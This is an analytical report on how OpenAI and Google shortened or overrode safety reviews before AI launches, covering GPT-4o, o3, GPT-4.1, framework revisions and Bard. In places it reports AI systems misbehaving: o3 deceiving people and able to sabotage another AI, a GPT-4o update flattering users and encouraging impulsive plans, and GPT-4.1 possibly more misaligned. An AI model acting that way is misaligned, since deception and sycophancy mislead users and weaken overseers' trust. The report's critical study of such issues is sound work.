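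Kahn and colleagues describe a harder week than the representative did. One source told them that the teams had nine days for the safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to meet the launch date. The Post's single week may cover only the catastrophic-risk tests. Another source called the launch "unusually chaotic even by OpenAI standards". Safety staff pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them, over the objections of the commercial teams, but this time she said that the date could not change. If this is right, safety staff failed to get a concession they had sometimes won before. However, this account rests on one anonymous source, and a single refusal does not show that Murati had stopped granting delays.

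Accounts also conflict on whether the testing was complete. According to Kahn and colleagues, staff had not entirely finished or verified it when GPT-4o launched, and the safety team's judgement that the model was safe was only preliminary. The representative said the tests were complete. Both could be right if staff had run every test but not yet checked all the results. Checking comes last and is the obvious step to shorten when a launch date can't move, but without it, errors in the scores can go uncorrected.

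OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published that August, states that outside red teamers had access to versions of the model from early March, and that the company ran the framework's evaluations throughout training, with "a final sweep" before launch. The disputed week was probably this final sweep rather than all of the testing. Earlier tests may have given the team a good idea of what to expect, but the last round matters because the version that users get can differ from the ones that staff tested in March.

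### A higher score for persuasion

In the autumn a more serious allegation emerged, that GPT-4o might have exceeded the risk limit for release. Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024) summarises a Wall Street Journal report of 27 September, in which employees complained of rushed launches and inadequate safety testing. According to Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024), the Journal reported that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite concerns that it was too risky and insufficiently tested. Kahn and colleagues confirmed parts of the Journal's account with several sources of their own.

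One of these sources said that after the launch, a safety researcher found GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion. The researcher told colleagues that the model, which OpenAI had rated Medium, might be High. OpenAI's framework had included a worked example of a High persuasion score. In it, the preparedness team reports the score, the advisory group accepts the evidence, and OpenAI does not release the model until safeguards reduce the risk to Medium.

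OpenAI replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw and that Medium was correct. Kahn and colleagues do not report what the flaw was, or whether the advisory group reconsidered the grade. OpenAI's explanation is still plausible, because the framework set the two grades far apart. A Medium model was about as persuasive as a newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a random stranger. A High one had to match "a country-wide change agent", someone who could dramatically affect an election. It would be surprising if a model that had only just reached Medium were that persuasive.

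OpenAI also offered a much weaker reason for confidence, saying that "hundreds of millions of people" had used the model safely since May. NASA drew the same kind of comfort from shuttles that returned safely. But someone a chatbot has convinced of something false may never realize it, and so has no reason to report it. OpenAI was answering a reporter, and it did not present this record as its only evidence or as grounds for testing the next model less. Still, this is the clearest case in the GPT-4o episode of someone treating the absence of known trouble as support for a disputed safety judgement.

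### Results after 87 days

OpenAI dated the system card 8 August 2024, 87 days after the launch. The disclosure was late but broke no deadline, because the White House commitments set none. Until then, people outside the company knew OpenAI had rated the risk Medium but could not examine the tests behind the rating. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London, told the Post in July that there were "no meaningful assurances" that companies faithfully followed their own policies.

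In the card, OpenAI reports that the Safety Advisory Group recommended grading GPT-4o "borderline medium" for persuasion before mitigations and Low in the other three categories. The overall grade was the highest of the four, so it was Medium. To test persuasion in text, OpenAI measured how much GPT-4o's articles and chatbots shifted people's opinions on selected political topics, and compared the effect with that of articles by professional writers. The model's material was not more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons. This result just crossed the threshold for Medium, which OpenAI had set in advance.

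The voice version stayed at Low. OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not close, and compared GPT-4o's audio clips and spoken conversations with human ones. The model's clips shifted opinions 78% as much as the human clips, and its conversations 65% as much as those with a person. A week later, both effects had almost disappeared.

OpenAI's section on persuasion does not mention a reading above Medium, even as an error. The researcher may have found it only after 8 August, since Kahn and colleagues give no date. If OpenAI already knew of the reading and had found the flaw, a short explanation in the card would have let outside researchers check its reasoning. The published card supports the grade OpenAI gave in May but cannot settle the dispute about the later tests.

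Some outside testing also came late. METR and Apollo Research, two independent organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities, worked with OpenAI on GPT-4o only after the company had released the text version. Outside red teaming continued until late June, more than six weeks after launch. The number of external experts OpenAI credited rose from more than 70 in May to more than 100 by August.

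But much of the red teaming concerned speech, and OpenAI had not yet given most users the new voice mode. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reported that OpenAI had postponed the feature until the autumn because safety tests were still under way. Safety work therefore did delay the release of the part of GPT-4o with the least familiar risks. This is good evidence that OpenAI did not always put launch dates ahead of safety work, though postponing one feature was easier than postponing a live event scheduled for the day before Google's.

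By the following spring, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* was citing GPT-4o as an example to follow, promising that the company would continue publishing its findings "with each frontier model release, just as we've done for GPT‑4o". This was fair for the voice mode, since the system card appeared while OpenAI was still trying the feature out with a limited group. But the findings for the text model came almost three months after its release. OpenAI had either forgotten this delay or stopped counting it as one, and later employees would not learn of it from that sentence.

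### Whether a week was long enough

The scores in the card give some idea of how close GPT-4o came to the level at which OpenAI would have needed further safeguards before releasing it.

| Risk | What counted as High | What OpenAI reported | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Finding valuable flaws in well-defended systems and showing how to exploit them, without human help | Solved 19% of high-school hacking tasks, none at college level and 1% at professional level | Low |
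| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helping an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or a person with basic training to create a known one | Scored 69% on questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting | Low (biological threats only) |
| Persuasion | Matching "a country-wide change agent" | Did better than human writers in 3 of 12 comparisons, but not overall | Medium |
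| Model autonomy | Carrying out open-ended AI research that would bring self-improvement significantly closer | Succeeded in none of 100 trials on tasks that test whether a model can copy itself and acquire resources | Low |

On cyberattacks and autonomy, GPT-4o was so far below High risk that a few more weeks of testing would probably not have changed the decision. In the hacking tests, it had ten attempts at each task and tools for running and correcting its code, but it solved hardly anything above high-school level. METR later gave the model 86 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general research, and did not find a significant increase in ability over GPT-4. OpenAI also found GPT-4o about equal to GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, so its staff already knew a good deal about what a text model of that strength could do.

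The weapons results are harder to judge. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a version of GPT-4o that would not refuse dangerous requests. It designed the questions with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents. But the score of 69% comes from a separate set of automated questions, and it doesn't show how much the model would help someone in a laboratory. Although the category included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, the card gives results only for biological ones.

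Persuasion is the one category in which extra time might have made a practical difference. Whether GPT-4o was Low or Medium did not matter to the release, since OpenAI could release a model at either grade. It would have taken a large error to turn a barely Medium model into a High one, and the researcher's later reading suggested just such an error. If OpenAI is right about the flaw, the grade in May was correct and the week had produced the right answer. With another month before the launch, though, staff might have run the second set of tests, found the flaw and settled the argument while the model was still inside the company. (An outside researcher told Fortune (2025) that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release, in defence of OpenAI's decision to stop tracking it under the framework.)

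On this evidence, a week was probably long enough to get the result right but too short for staff to be confident in it. Part of the reassurance comes from work done after the launch, such as METR's, which OpenAI's leaders did not have on 13 May. Their experience with GPT-4 also gave them reason for caution. GPT-4's testers had six months and found some of its concerning capabilities only after two, according to TechBriefly's (2025) summary of a Financial Times report. GPT-4 was a much bigger step beyond its predecessor than GPT-4o was, so it probably needed longer testing. Even so, a clean result after seven or nine days does not rule out problems that testers would have found in the ninth week.

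A longer round of catastrophic-risk tests would still have missed some dangers. During early testing, OpenAI noticed that some people talked to GPT-4o as if they had formed a bond with it. One told the model, "This is our last day together." In the system card, the company calls such cases apparently benign but says it needs to find out how they develop over longer periods, and it planned to study emotional reliance further. Its framework covered only catastrophes, so a model could pass every test in it and still harm a lonely user. Reviewers cannot observe dependence that takes months to form if their review ends before the model has long-term users, whether it lasts a week or much longer.

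### Why people who expected a pass were dismayed

The Post reported that many employees were dismayed even though they expected GPT-4o to pass. Their reaction is more informative than a complaint from people who believed the model was dangerous, because it suggests that they objected to how OpenAI had treated the review. They still thought the company should know a model was safe before committing to a launch, even if everyone could guess the result. If rushed reviews had become normal to them, they would have concluded that a week was enough because the outcome was never in doubt.

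The preparedness representative kept to the same standard. He had good reason to defend the week, and he did defend the tests, but he said the team should not repeat the timing. Saying "Let's not do it again" is close to the opposite of citing the last exception as a precedent. But the people who said it did not choose the date, and Murati had already turned down a request to move it.

The staff's expectation may also have influenced management. If executives heard from their own experts that GPT-4o was very likely to pass, they could honestly have concluded that a short review was a small risk. The Decoder suggests a similar explanation for the rush, that management may think people exaggerate the dangers of today's AI models. Its other explanation is recklessness. An executive who thinks the dangers are exaggerated may never have shared the testers' view of what the review was for, so he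 need not have lowered any standard over the years.

Leike resigned within days of the launch and wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He and Sutskever, who left the same week, had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. Leike had complained to the board about the company's priorities long before then. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* also describes disagreements with management over security, monitoring, preparedness and several other subjects. The hurried week of GPT-4o tests is consistent with his complaint, but these accounts don't give it as his reason for leaving.

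William Saunders, a research engineer, resigned in February, three months before GPT-4o came out, so he did not witness the week in May. In a podcast interview he described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work, done to meet product shipping dates. If he was right, GPT-4o was not the first launch at which the company rushed safety work to meet a date, and it had already repeated the practice by the time the representative said "again". Saunders said he did not want to end up working on "the Titanic of AI". He was most unsettled that a company trying to change the world had the priorities of an ordinary product company when it released things. He had seen the pattern several times and had not got used to it. However, he and Leike both left, so their objections are weak evidence of how those who stayed came to see such launches.

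OpenAI soon had a chance to keep its promise of more time. On 12 September 2024, four months after GPT-4o, it released a preview of o1, a model designed to reason through problems before answering. Kahn and colleagues report that Altman pushed to turn o1 into a product almost as soon as its training ended, largely to show potential investors that OpenAI was still ahead. Some staff thought it was too inconsistent and not safe enough. Many of the teams under Murati were convinced it wasn't ready, and one source said their objections were overruled. In October, OpenAI was still working to make the model's answers safer and more helpful, work it normally finished before a launch.

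OpenAI responded with a statement from two members of its board's safety committee, the computer scientist Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency. They said that the release of o1 had demonstrated rigorous evaluations and that OpenAI had delivered the model safely. They may be right about the evaluations. The objections Kahn and colleagues describe concern the state of the product as well as its safety, and they give no figure for how long the tests took and do not report that the Safety Advisory Group advised against release. Even so, a second dispute over safety and the launch schedule within four months suggests that the promise of more time had not changed who set the date, which is one of the signs we would look for based on Vaughan's account.

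A company's attitude can also change because its staff changes. Kahn and colleagues report that nearly half of OpenAI's safety researchers resigned within six months in 2024, while the company more than doubled in under a year, to almost 1,800 people. Many of the newcomers came from large technology companies. Some of the remaining staff told the reporters they hoped for fewer conflicts now that colleagues they considered too worried about safety, and too reluctant to release anything, were choosing to leave.

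## OpenAI in 2025: testing cut to days, and an update released over testers' doubts

After launching GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI promised to leave more time for safety testing. In April 2025, people familiar with its testing told the Financial Times that the company was instead leaving less time. In the three weeks after that report, OpenAI released a model without a system card, rewrote its Preparedness Framework, and had to withdraw a ChatGPT update that some of its testers had found odd.

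### Six months for GPT-4, days for o3

The Financial Times published its report on 11 April 2025, citing eight people. They said OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models, with fewer resources than before, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers of GPT-4 had up to six months. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* added that OpenAI might release its next reasoning model, o3, as early as the following week, leaving testers less than a week.

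One person familiar with the o3 tests said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." This person thought demand for the models made OpenAI want to release them faster, which they called "a recipe for disaster". Someone who knew about the GPT-4 tests said OpenAI was "just not prioritising public safety at all".

Unlike NASA's engineers, the person who described the o3 tests remembered the earlier standard and did not use the hurried GPT-4o launch as the benchmark. This person thought testing should have become more thorough as the models grew more powerful. By that standard, even another six months might have been too little.

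All eight sources were either OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). Outside testers have good reason to stay anonymous. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), published that November, includes contract extracts showing that they sign non-disclosure agreements and need the company's written approval before they publish anything. But the sources' anonymity makes the report harder to assess, because readers can't tell how many of the eight had worked on o3 or which tests they ran. An outside tester with five days' access may know little about what OpenAI's own staff had been doing for the previous two months.

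Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had raised the Indian Bing test, complained that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could really do, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

### Earlier versions and missing tests

OpenAI also often tested "checkpoints", copies of a model saved before the company had finished working on it. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that a former technical employee called this bad practice because OpenAI may go on to change the model. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were almost identical to the models it released.

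OpenAI's documents partly support both sides. In its system card for o3-mini, a smaller model released before o3, OpenAI listed a "near-final" checkpoint among the versions it had tested and warned that scores for the model in use might differ. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before its release in February 2025.

Some testing on unfinished versions is unavoidable, because a tester who wants a month with a model before launch has to start before the model is finished. OpenAI says it has given outsiders early checkpoints since GPT-4, so the practice was not new. It becomes a problem if nobody has time to repeat the important tests on the final version, and a shorter schedule makes that more likely.

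The complaint about fine-tuning is more serious. An attacker might train a model further on specialist material, such as virology research, to make it more useful for building a weapon. To find out how much this would help, testers have to try it themselves, which takes special datasets and outside experts. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had done such tests only on older, less capable models. In the o3-mini system card, OpenAI reported that a fine-tuned GPT-4o could solve one biological task, but gave no such result for its newer models.

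A short review did not violate OpenAI's 2023 framework, but the framework called for tests on fine-tuned copies of models. If OpenAI skipped those tests on its newer models, it left out part of the review described in its own policy, which is a separate issue from whether a week is enough time for testing.

### "A good balance"

Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, defended the shorter tests, saying the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are", as quoted by TechBriefly. OpenAI said it needed less time because it had automated many of its tests. It kept its heaviest testing for catastrophic risks, and said it had tested its models for those risks and put protections in place. On fine-tuning, OpenAI said that no standard required a particular procedure, and that it followed best practice and described its methods openly.

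Automation saves time, which answers part of the criticism, but automated tests mostly find problems that someone has already thought to look for. GPT-4's testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. People also have to interpret surprising scores, which was one of the steps in dispute after GPT-4o.

OpenAI also argued that testers needed less time, and did not claim to have given them the extra time it had promised in 2024. The argument may be right, but it changed what the company considered sufficient, which is one of the signs of normalization. The testers who spoke to the Financial Times did not share the new view.

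OpenAI released o3 the following week. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither o3 nor the smaller o4-mini had reached the High threshold in any tracked area, according to The Decoder. Apollo Research found that o3 sometimes deceived people when this served its goal and could sabotage another AI system if told to, but did not pursue harmful goals on its own. Outside testers could evidently learn something useful in the time they had, but we don't know what they would have found with more.

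### Why the durations are hard to compare

The fall from six months to under a week looks enormous, but the reported figures measure different things.

| Model | Reported time | Who had that time | What complicates the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Up to six months | Testers generally | OpenAI was still adjusting the model during those months |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Seven to nine days | OpenAI's safety staff | Outside red teaming had begun in early March |
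| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | One week | METR | METR had an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 (April 2025) | Less than a week | Some testers | Nobody has reported which tests the figure covers |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Several weeks | Outside reviewers | They checked OpenAI's methods and results and did not repeat the tests |

The GPT-4 figure is the longest time available for a whole programme of testing, while the o3 figure is the shortest time that some participants got. The GPT-4o launch alone could produce a similar contrast, because outside red teamers started about ten weeks before release and the disputed round of catastrophic-risk tests took about one week.

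OpenAI also began its 2025 testing with more tools than GPT-4's testers had, including ready-made tests, and with more experience with reasoning models, including o1 and o3-mini.

For these reasons, it would be wrong to conclude that OpenAI tested o3 about thirty times less carefully than GPT-4. The testers' judgement that the work had become less thorough is better evidence, because it accounts for some of these differences. It would be fairer to compare one group doing the same job on each model, but OpenAI has not published that information.

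The last row shows that OpenAI could still spend weeks on a difficult test. It planned to release gpt-oss's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone could retrain it. To estimate the worst an attacker could do, OpenAI therefore fine-tuned the model and asked outside experts to review the work. OpenAI says it changed its procedure after their comments and recorded which suggestions it had rejected.

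### GPT-4.1 and the missing system card

On 14 April, three days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a model aimed mainly at programmers. It published no system card, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. This broke no clear rule, because the July 2023 White House commitments did not require a report on every new model.

GPT-4.1 was still considerably better than GPT-4o. It scored 21.4 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025). In its announcement, OpenAI said paid graders preferred websites built by GPT-4.1 to those built by GPT-4o 80% of the time.

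OpenAI kept similar discretion in its new framework, published the next day. It promised to publish safety findings for frontier models, but it decides which models qualify. The framework covers smaller updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. Under such a rule, a company could release several improved models in a row without publishing a card for any of them.

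A model's capability is also a poor guide to how well it behaves. *GPT 4.1*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, reports that two research teams independently found evidence that the model could be more misaligned than GPT-4o, meaning more likely to act against its developer's intentions. Owain Evans of Oxford University led one team, and the other worked at SplxAI, a company that red-teams AI systems. Customers might have learned from a system card whether OpenAI had looked for this problem.

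In mid-May, when OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it published some of the missing results on a new Safety Evaluations Hub. The model scored 0.99 out of 1 for avoiding unsafe answers and 0.96 for resisting people's attempts to trick it into breaking its rules. On an academic collection of such tricks, it scored 0.23, below o3 and GPT-4o mini. Developers had already been using the model for a month. OpenAI had responded to the criticism, and the public scores were better than nothing, but they did not replace a full account of the tests and the reasons for release.

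The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he hated "the precedent this sets". That spring Google was also publishing safety results late, so his worry was plausible. But the accounts of GPT-4.1 don't show any OpenAI manager citing that launch to justify releasing another model without a system card.

### What OpenAI changed in its framework

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April, shortly before it released o3. Some changes brought the rules closer to the company's existing practice, but others are harder to classify.

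Fine-tuning is the clearest example of OpenAI loosening a rule towards what it was apparently already doing. In 2023 OpenAI said it would test fine-tuned copies. In the 2025 version, it says testers should match their methods to the access it expects attackers to have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released". That would require the test for gpt-oss but not necessarily for o3. If the Financial Times was right, OpenAI was already following the looser practice before it changed the rule, which it did within days of the report. OpenAI did not mention the narrower requirement in its list of twelve key changes. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, publicly criticised it for dropping the requirement without saying so.

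OpenAI can defend the change itself. An attacker who can't retrain a model can't exploit a danger that appears only after retraining, and testers must still use the strongest settings and a version that hardly ever refuses. But the missing test would matter if someone stole the weights. If OpenAI had considered that risk and thought it small, it could have said so in the list of changes.

The company also stopped prioritizing the yearly safety drills it had promised in 2023. It now preferred continuous red teaming, which may be better at finding weak safeguards but doesn't give managers practice in telling colleagues that a launch has to wait.

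OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and it decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It planned to rely instead on its usage rules, which limit political campaigning, and on investigations of misuse.

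Under the new version, a suspicion like the one about GPT-4o's persuasion grade could not delay a release. The reason OpenAI gave for the change would apply to any company's models, even though the change looks convenient for OpenAI. The company also maintained that GPT-4o's Medium grade was correct. If so, the change did not excuse an earlier breach.

OpenAI also abolished the Low and Medium grades, saying they had played no practical part in its work. The grades had not affected decisions to release models, but they had given outsiders useful information. Readers of a system card may now learn only that a model did not reach High.

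### If a rival goes first

The most controversial addition lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards for the same kind of danger. For example, if a rival let anyone use a model that can help novices make biological weapons, OpenAI might stop checking its own customers' identities while keeping its filters on dangerous questions.

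Under the conditions it set, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

The argument for the clause is that a safeguard achieves less when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Keeping it may inconvenience honest customers while hardly slowing an attacker. But every developer can make this argument about every other. If OpenAI may lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company, a third company can use OpenAI's new level as its own excuse. OpenAI says its conditions are meant to avoid such a "race to the bottom", but the minimum they set for its safeguards depends on how careless the rival is.

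OpenAI would investigate the rival, estimate the extra risk and decide whether its own protections were still better. No outside body has to agree that the conditions are met. The Safety Advisory Group may also consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether safeguards are good enough for an ordinary release. OpenAI does not make the same promise to announce that judgement publicly.

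OpenAI does not seem to have written the clause to cover something it had already done. In the same document, the company said that even without safeguards, its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. It therefore had few such safeguards to relax. Its leaders could already accept remaining risks, reject the advisory group's advice or rewrite the policy. The clause mostly made an existing option explicit, and by requiring an announcement, it made that option somewhat harder to use quietly.

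But writing a choice down can also make it more acceptable. In 2024, an employee who objected to weaker safeguards could say that the framework didn't permit them, whereas after April 2025 a manager could point to the clause that did. Whether this lowers standards depends on how OpenAI uses the clause and how freely outsiders can check. OpenAI (2026) published a further framework relating parts of its policy to new legal requirements in California and the European Union, so its safety rules were no longer entirely voluntary.

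### The update that flattered users

Nine days after publishing the new framework, OpenAI began releasing an update to the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of the problem.

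OpenAI gave a much fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. The company had made five major updates to the chatbot's personality and helpfulness in the previous year. For each, staff combined changes they had tested separately. They then trained the model by rating its answers and making highly rated kinds of answers more likely.

For this update, OpenAI added ratings from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them. The new ratings and the other changes had each looked helpful on their own, but OpenAI's early conclusion was that together they had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

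In the review, automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally gave good results. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Expert staff spent time talking to it, in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some said it "felt" slightly off. They were concerned about its tone and style but did not explicitly report sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

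No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had promised to study emotional reliance when it published GPT-4o's system card in August 2024, and it had researchers working on the problem, but more than eight months later their work was still not part of the review. The tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users, not with a friendly chatbot encouraging someone's bad idea.

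The A/B test was also weak because OpenAI partly judged its results by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just used in training. A model that had learned to win approval was therefore likely to do well. The good result showed that users liked the update in the short run, but it was also a sign that the model was too eager to please.

OpenAI had to choose between these results and its testers' unease. It wrote that "we decided to launch the model" because of the positive signals from users. It did not say who made the decision or report that any tester had asked for a delay. This comes close to overruling a review, but the testers' reported feeling that something was off is weaker than advice not to release.

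The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched the early reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The testers had doubts about the update, but OpenAI gave them too little weight because its numbers were favourable. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the testers ran out of time. The engineers who worried about the cold before the Challenger launch also faced a process that favoured measurements over experts' unease, though OpenAI, unlike NASA, could withdraw its product within days.

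OpenAI's expectations may also have mattered. It did not announce the update in advance because it thought the change would be "fairly subtle". After a year of such updates, staff could easily have come to see the next one as routine. OpenAI drew a similar lesson, writing that there was "no such thing as a ‘small’ launch".

OpenAI also called the release "the wrong call" and promised to change its procedure. Problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality could now block a launch, even when staff had only impressions of a problem and the A/B results looked good. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It would also announce smaller updates and describe their known limitations.

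The software developer Simon Willison had found OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", but Willison (2025) compared the second to a good report on a system failure. The second explanation is unusually frank, and OpenAI would have had little reason to write it if it had come to accept ignoring its testers. But the company published it after users had already exposed the problem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) returned to the subject that July, prompted by a New York Times article about people whose conversations with chatbots had sent them "spiraling".

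The rule OpenAI promised is stricter than the old one, which counts against normalization. It will be hardest to follow when the test results look good, a launch date is close, and one experienced tester still has a bad feeling about the model. OpenAI promised to take such concerns seriously but did not give testers the power to stop a launch.

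## Google: objections to Bard in 2023 and late model cards in 2025

In March 2023, two reviewers at Google advised against launching the company's chatbot, Bard. According to people familiar with the process, their manager removed their advice from the review document. Google launched Bard the same month.

Two years later, critics accused Google of late disclosure. Google opened its most capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to the public on 25 March 2025 and published the model card 22 days later. It said it had already tested the model. Google described the product as an experiment both times. In 2023 the manager cited this to explain why reviewers could not recommend for or against a launch, and in 2025 Google cited it to explain why there was no card.

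### A faster route to approval

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, Communications Today's repost of a New York Times article from April 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red".

The New York Times obtained a slide presentation on how Google planned to catch up, and Khaleej Times republished its report. Google had set up a fast-track review called "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check whether its technology is fair and ethical to approve AI products more quickly. The company would also find ways for teams building AI products to review their own work and would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted. Google made accuracy and safety priorities for a planned demonstration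 of a chatbot in search. For other products it set a lower bar, aiming to curb hateful or dangerous material without necessarily preventing it. The slides are good evidence of what Google intended, but they don't show which products went through Green Lane, and none of the reports on Bard says that Bard did.

Google also discussed lowering its fairness standard for product launches. Jen Gennai led its Responsible Innovation group, whose job was to uphold the company's AI principles. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a republished Bloomberg investigation, describes a meeting she called that December. Google scored products in several categories to decide whether they were ready to release to the public. Gennai said child safety still had to reach 100%, but suggested that a product might not need 99% on fairness, Google's term for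 reducing bias, and could launch at "80, 85 percent, or something".

Few companies have loosened a standard by a stated amount, as Google did here. Gennai proposed the change to her staff in one meeting, and speed was the reason. It looks like a deliberate trade, and it was not the gradual, unnoticed drift that Vaughan described at NASA. It could still have led to drift later, since someone who joined the group in 2024 might have learned 85% as the normal standard, but Bloomberg does not report which thresholds Google used after Bard.

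The pressure came from above Gennai. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told executives on a technology review council to fast-track AI projects. In a recording that the New York Times reviewed, Gennai told her staff that he had said, "This is the company priority," and then, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some of the executives replied that they would maintain safety standards. This is Gennai's retelling, but she gave it to her own staff at the time, not to a reporter afterwards.

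Microsoft executive Sam Schillace was blunter in an internal email in March 2023. He wrote that it was an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about problems the company could fix later, because the first company to introduce a product would win in the long term.

### The reviewers' risk assessment

Gennai's group had already listed ways chatbots could do harm. They could give people false information, help them harass others online, and hurt users who became emotionally attached to them.

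In March 2023 two members of the group submitted their risk evaluation of Bard and recommended blocking its launch. They believed the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements and was not ready despite its safeguards. Two people familiar with the process told the New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and downplayed the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled the evaluation. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

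Gennai told the New York Times that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead, and that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and listed more risks and harms. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, who decided on a limited experimental launch with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

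Gennai says the recommendation did not belong in the document, and she does not deny in either reply that she removed it. The remaining dispute is about how serious the document made the risks sound. Both sides could be right, because an editor can lengthen a list of risks and still soften the wording. Neither newspaper published the two versions.

What the senior leaders knew when they decided matters more. If they had read that two reviewers wanted to block Bard, they overruled a review, which they probably had the authority to do. If they received a list of risks without the recommendation, they may have decided without knowing that anyone had advised against the launch. In her statement to Bloomberg, Gennai described the risks she passed on but did not mention passing on the recommendation.

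It is also unclear whether Google's rules required Bard to pass this review. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of Google's products were almost entirely voluntary, with exceptions for research papers, Google Cloud's deals and products, and sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. If Bard fell outside these exceptions, Google broke no written rule by launching it against the reviewers' advice, and the case against the company is that it asked its experts and then disregarded them.

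Reviewers are most useful for new kinds of products whose faults the company doesn't yet understand, but companies are also most likely to call those products experiments. If that label stops reviewers from giving a recommendation, as Gennai's explanation implies, they have the least say over these products.

Google had a reasonable argument for a limited trial. Two of its executives wrote of Bard at the launch that "the next critical step in improving it is to get feedback from more people", according to TechNewsWorld. Google also told the New York Times that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of its internal debates. If so, the objections changed the launch, though they did not stop it. But employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had already decided in December to call Bard an experiment, thinking that the public might then forgive its shortcomings. If the employees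 are right, the label was partly meant to protect Google's reputation, and Google chose it months before the reviewers wrote their evaluation.

### What employees wrote about Bard

Shortly before launching Bard, Google asked employees to try it. Bloomberg saw screenshots of their comments. One employee called it "a pathological liar" and another called it "cringe-worthy". One who asked how to land a plane regularly got advice that would lead to a crash. Another wrote that its answers about scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death".

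In February 2023, someone posted in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong on simple facts.

Bloomberg's report appeared on 19 April, less than a month after the launch, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). The messages were written even earlier, so they are better evidence of what people thought than former OpenAI employees' recollections of 2022. They also show that objections extended well beyond the small group whose job was to raise them. However, most of the messages concern Bard's quality, and none of the employees quoted said Google had skipped a particular test. Employees who found Bard embarrassing were not necessarily worried about its safety review. Staff had already mocked Bard's February announcement as "rushed" and "botched", according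 to gHacks' *Google employees criticize Bard's botched announcement*, and those complaints were about a poorly prepared event.

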